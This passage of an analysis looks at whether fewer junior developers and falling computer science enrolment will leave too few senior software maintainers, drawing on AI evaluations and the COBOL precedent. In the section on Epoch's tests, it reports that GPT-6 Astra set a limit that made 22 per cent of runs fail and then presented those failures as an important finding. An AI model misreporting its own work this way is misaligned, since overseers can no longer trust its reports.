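| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 978 | 885 | 952 |
| 5 | 965 | 894 | 927 |
| 10 | 936 | 913 | 913 |
| 20 | 894 | 942 | 934 |
| Long run | 810 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A permanent cut in juniors reduces the number of seniors slowly. After five years the country has lost only 3.5 per cent of its seniors, which an employer could easily mistake for a slow year of recruitment. The eventual percentage loss of seniors always equals the percentage cut in juniors, but it happens sooner if seniors leave at a higher rate. If 8 per cent of seniors left each year, and there had been enough juniors before the cut to replace them, the same cut would leave 893 seniors after ten years instead of 936.

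Much of the loss of seniors from a hiring freeze comes after the freeze ends. In the last column, hiring returns to normal after three years, but the number of seniors keeps falling for another six. If nobody qualifies for three years, the resulting shortfall of 115 seniors takes 17 years to halve at the normal rate of training. Closing it within five years would take about 318 juniors, 50% more than usual, with fewer seniors available to teach them.

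Training quality matters as much as hiring. Raising the share of juniors who qualify each year from 20 to 24.7 per cent would cancel out the 19 per cent cut. If AI did so much of the work that only 15 per cent qualified each year, the long-run number of seniors would fall to 608.

The forecast also treats all seniors as equally skilled. In Ide's model, expertise can decline even when the number of juniors holds steady, because more of them learn from weaker mentors. Colleges told the Associated Press that most of their graduates find jobs, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI (*Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market*, 2026). After five years as the only developer at a small firm, a graduate may count as a senior in surveys even though nobody has ever corrected their work.

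### How much more each senior would have to handle

A fall from 1,000 seniors to 936 is a shortage only if the amount of work does not fall as well. If the number of systems that need upkeep grows by 5 per cent a year, it will be 1.63 times as large after ten years. Each senior would then have to maintain 74 per cent more systems than today (1.63 ÷ 0.936 = 1.74).

| Yearly growth in systems | Work per senior after ten years, no cut in juniors | With 19% fewer juniors |
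|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 times | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 1.63 times | 1.74 times |
| 10% | 2.59 times | 2.77 times |

Over ten years, growth in the amount of software matters far more than the cut in juniors, but nobody has a good measure of that growth. Counting new apps would overstate it, because most have few users and their makers can abandon them without harm. Counting only systems that people rely on could understate it, because AI-written code may take more work to maintain. If upkeep took 20 per cent longer per system, 1.74 would become 2.09.

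To handle 1.74 times as much, a senior has to save about 43 per cent of the time each system now takes. If agents do 60 per cent of the work but checking it uses up a third of the time saved, the net saving is 40 per cent. The senior can then handle 1.67 times as much, slightly less than the 1.74 needed.

### Whether AI can make up the difference

A factor of 1.74 over ten years is an improvement of 5.7 per cent a year, which looks easy to achieve given recent progress in AI. The non-profit METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

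The ability to do longer tasks does not translate directly into time saved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured time saved in a pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

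This is just above 1.74, and it came from replacing one model with a newer one, not from adding AI to unaided work. But the task was unusually suitable for AI, because anyone can time a script to check whether it runs faster. Maintaining a payroll system involves questions that can't be settled by timing the code, such as whether an odd rule for part-time staff is a mistake or part of an old union agreement.

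*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment, also covers work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check, as do many decisions about old systems, though neither task resembles software maintenance.

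Models do well at changing existing code when tests can decide whether a change works. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Fable 5 solved 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An organisation could expect a lot of help from such a model if the organisation's system has thorough tests, and less if it has none.

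People who try new models on practical work disagree about how good they are. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra one of the first models that are fully capable engineers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came top overall in a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but was bad at software engineering. Both assessments may be right, because they cover different versions and different tasks, but the difference between them is a reason not to base a ten-year forecast of software maintenance on one model's score.

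#### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

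While running an experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A maintenance agent that misread the effect of its own change in this way could try to repair a part of the system that had been working properly.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

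The first round's top score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI saves 65 per cent of the time, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes, and Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements models meet may be the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. Still, a model does not have to replace a senior engineer completely to help one look after 1.74 times as many systems. Epoch has already partly automated making basic charts, and it removed that task from its tests because a model usually gets it right first time.

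None of these tests measured whether AI lets one person maintain more systems for years. Still, AI can probably provide the required factor of 1.74 for routine upkeep, such as security updates and fixes for well-described faults, and probably well within ten years. A general shortage of maintainers is therefore unlikely unless the amount of software grows much faster than 5 per cent a year. There is more likely to be a shortage of people who can decide what a poorly documented system should do and take responsibility for changing it.

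### Fewer computer science students

The model's assumption that firms can always find juniors is starting to look doubtful. In autumn 2026, enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 per cent.

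Undergraduate computing programmes have lost 18 per cent of their students over two years and graduate programmes 27 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Together with the latest falls, these figures imply drops of roughly 6 and 19 per cent respectively the year before, so the undergraduate decline has sped up while the graduate decline has slowed.

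A 12 per cent fall in one year is large for a total that covers several year groups. In a college with four equal year groups, the new one would have to shrink by about half to lower the total that much on its own. Part of the fall probably comes from students who were already enrolled and changed subject.

The decline probably has other causes besides fear of AI, especially at graduate level. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) also mentions costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that new full-time enrolment across science, engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen by about 10 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

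A fall in enrolment will take years to reduce the number of senior engineers. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and, at a qualifying rate of 20 per cent a year, become a senior around 2035. Adding the fall in enrolment to the fall in hiring would overstate the loss of future seniors. If employers want 19 per cent fewer juniors and colleges produce 18 per cent fewer graduates, nearly every job still has a candidate. But if employers want the old number of juniors again in 2030, there will be too few graduates to fill the jobs.

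### Booms and busts in engineering

The economist Richard Freeman described a cycle of this kind in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). High starting salaries attract students, who graduate together about four years later and push salaries down. Low salaries then discourage new students, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

Suppose 50,000 engineers normally graduate each year and start on $100,000. Every 1,000 extra graduates lower the salary by $1,000, and every $1,000 increase in salary attracts 600 more students. A boom raises the salary to $120,000, so 12,000 extra students enrol. By the time they graduate, the boom is over, and the class of 62,000 has to accept $88,000. Fewer students enrol in response, and their class of 42,800 starts on $107,200. The swings shrink each time, but another boom could start them again.

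The number of computing graduates has risen and fallen in a similar way. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, US colleges awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004, many of them to students who had enrolled during the dot-com boom. The number fell to about 38,000 in 2009 and had passed 100,000 by 2021. Students who enrolled in the latest boom now face fewer junior jobs, and their difficulties are discouraging prospective students. Freeman's theory would predict a good job market for those who enrol now, while the subject is unpopular.

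That prediction assumes students look mainly at current salaries. Ryoo and Rosen challenged this in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), finding that students respond to the careers they can expect, and attributing the booms and busts largely to changes in demand. If they are right, today's students may be leaving computing because they correctly expect AI to reduce the need for developers, in which case smaller classes would not cause a shortage. But even well-informed students could be wrong about AI, since experts disagree about how much of a developer's work it will do by 2030.

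The effects described by Freeman and by Friebel and colleagues could also reinforce each other. In Friebel and colleagues' model, a shortage of seniors leads firms to hire many juniors at once. If that happens a few years after a bust in enrolment, firms will compete for a small number of graduates and raise their salaries. The high salaries will attract a large class of students, who will graduate when the shortage is ending.

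### COBOL as a precedent

Many large organisations already depend on programs whose authors are retiring. Banks, insurers and governments wrote much of their software in COBOL from the 1960s onwards, and a good deal of it still runs. In 2017 Reuters put the amount in use at 220 billion lines. Most universities stopped teaching COBOL, and new programmers chose other languages.

In a 2012 survey by the magazine Computerworld, half of the respondents said their COBOL staff were 45 or older on average, and 22 per cent said 55 or older. Someone aged 45 can work for another twenty years, so the first figure is weak evidence of an imminent shortage. Predictions of a COBOL crisis have repeatedly come too early, partly because employers persuaded staff to stay and brought back retirees.

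#### The unemployment claims of 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, new unemployment claims in the United States rose from about 200,000 a week to more than six million. Several states processed claims with COBOL programs, and many people waited weeks for money. In April, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL.

COBOL may not have been to blame for the failures, although the event became the standard example of what happens when maintainers run out. The historian Mar Hicks reports in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's COBOL program kept working and that the failures came from the newer Java website where people filed claims. States had also neglected these systems for years, and Congress changed the benefit rules during the rush.

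The delays were still costly. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete estimates that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in states with COBOL benefit systems than in other states. The states using COBOL may simply be those that spent too little on their systems, so the estimate is better evidence of the cost of neglect than of a shortage of programmers.

#### Pay and retraining

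If COBOL programmers were scarce, higher pay should have attracted more. Reuters reported in 2017 that experienced ones could earn more than $100 an hour when called in for urgent repairs. But that rate is a poor guide to the pay in a permanent job, and few students would plan a career around occasional emergencies in a language that other employers don't use.

After New Jersey's appeal, IBM and its partners offered free COBOL courses and a forum for finding programmers. A competent developer can learn to read COBOL in weeks. It takes much longer to learn why a particular benefits program treats seasonal workers differently, or which other program will fail if someone changes the length of a field. That knowledge is tacit, so a course can't replace it when the expert leaves. An employer therefore has to hire the replacement while the expert is still there, and pay two people for a time to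 do one job.

#### AI that reads and translates old code

AI could reduce this dependence by explaining old code and translating it into newer languages. Since 2023, IBM has sold an assistant that translates COBOL into Java. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Morgan Stanley had built a tool that turns old code into plain-English specifications, from which developers write new versions. The bank estimated that the tool had processed nine million lines and saved 280,000 hours in about five months, or one hour for every 32 lines. Outsiders cannot check the hours saved, but current models are good at producing a first explanation of unfamiliar code.

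Replacing an old system used to be so expensive that many organisations preferred to keep it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and over A$1 billion replacing its core banking system, according to Reuters. AI makes translating the old code much cheaper, but a bank would still have to move its customers' accounts and prove that the new system gives the right answers.

The usual way to check a translated program is to run it and the original on the same past cases. If a state tests its translated benefits software on ten million old claims and the two versions agree on 99.9 per cent, 10,000 claims differ. AI can group these by likely cause, but someone has to decide for each group whether the translation is wrong, the old program was wrong, or the old program contains an exception that the law requires. If everyone who knew about the exceptions has retired, the state may have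 to work them out from statutes and court decisions.

#### Where the comparison holds

The history of COBOL shows that software can stay in use after its authors retire, and that an organisation may not notice what expertise it has lost until it has to make an unusual change quickly. It also shows that employers will put off training for a long time while they can still hire veterans. The same problems could arise with AI-built systems. The most likely result would be expensive repairs and long delays in particular organisations, as with COBOL, rather than a sudden failure of software everywhere.

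The comparison with COBOL is too optimistic in two respects. While COBOL programmers grew older, the total number of developers was rising, so an employer could teach COBOL to someone who already knew how to design and debug large programs. A long fall in junior hiring would reduce the supply of such people in every language. Also, unlike a COBOL program, a vibe-coded system may never have had anyone who understood it, even when it was written.

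The comparison with COBOL is too pessimistic in other respects. AI-built systems mostly use popular languages that many developers can read, and they are new enough that their owners can still record the reasons for important decisions. Their owners also have tools that can read a million lines of code and answer questions about them, which the owners of COBOL systems lacked for decades.
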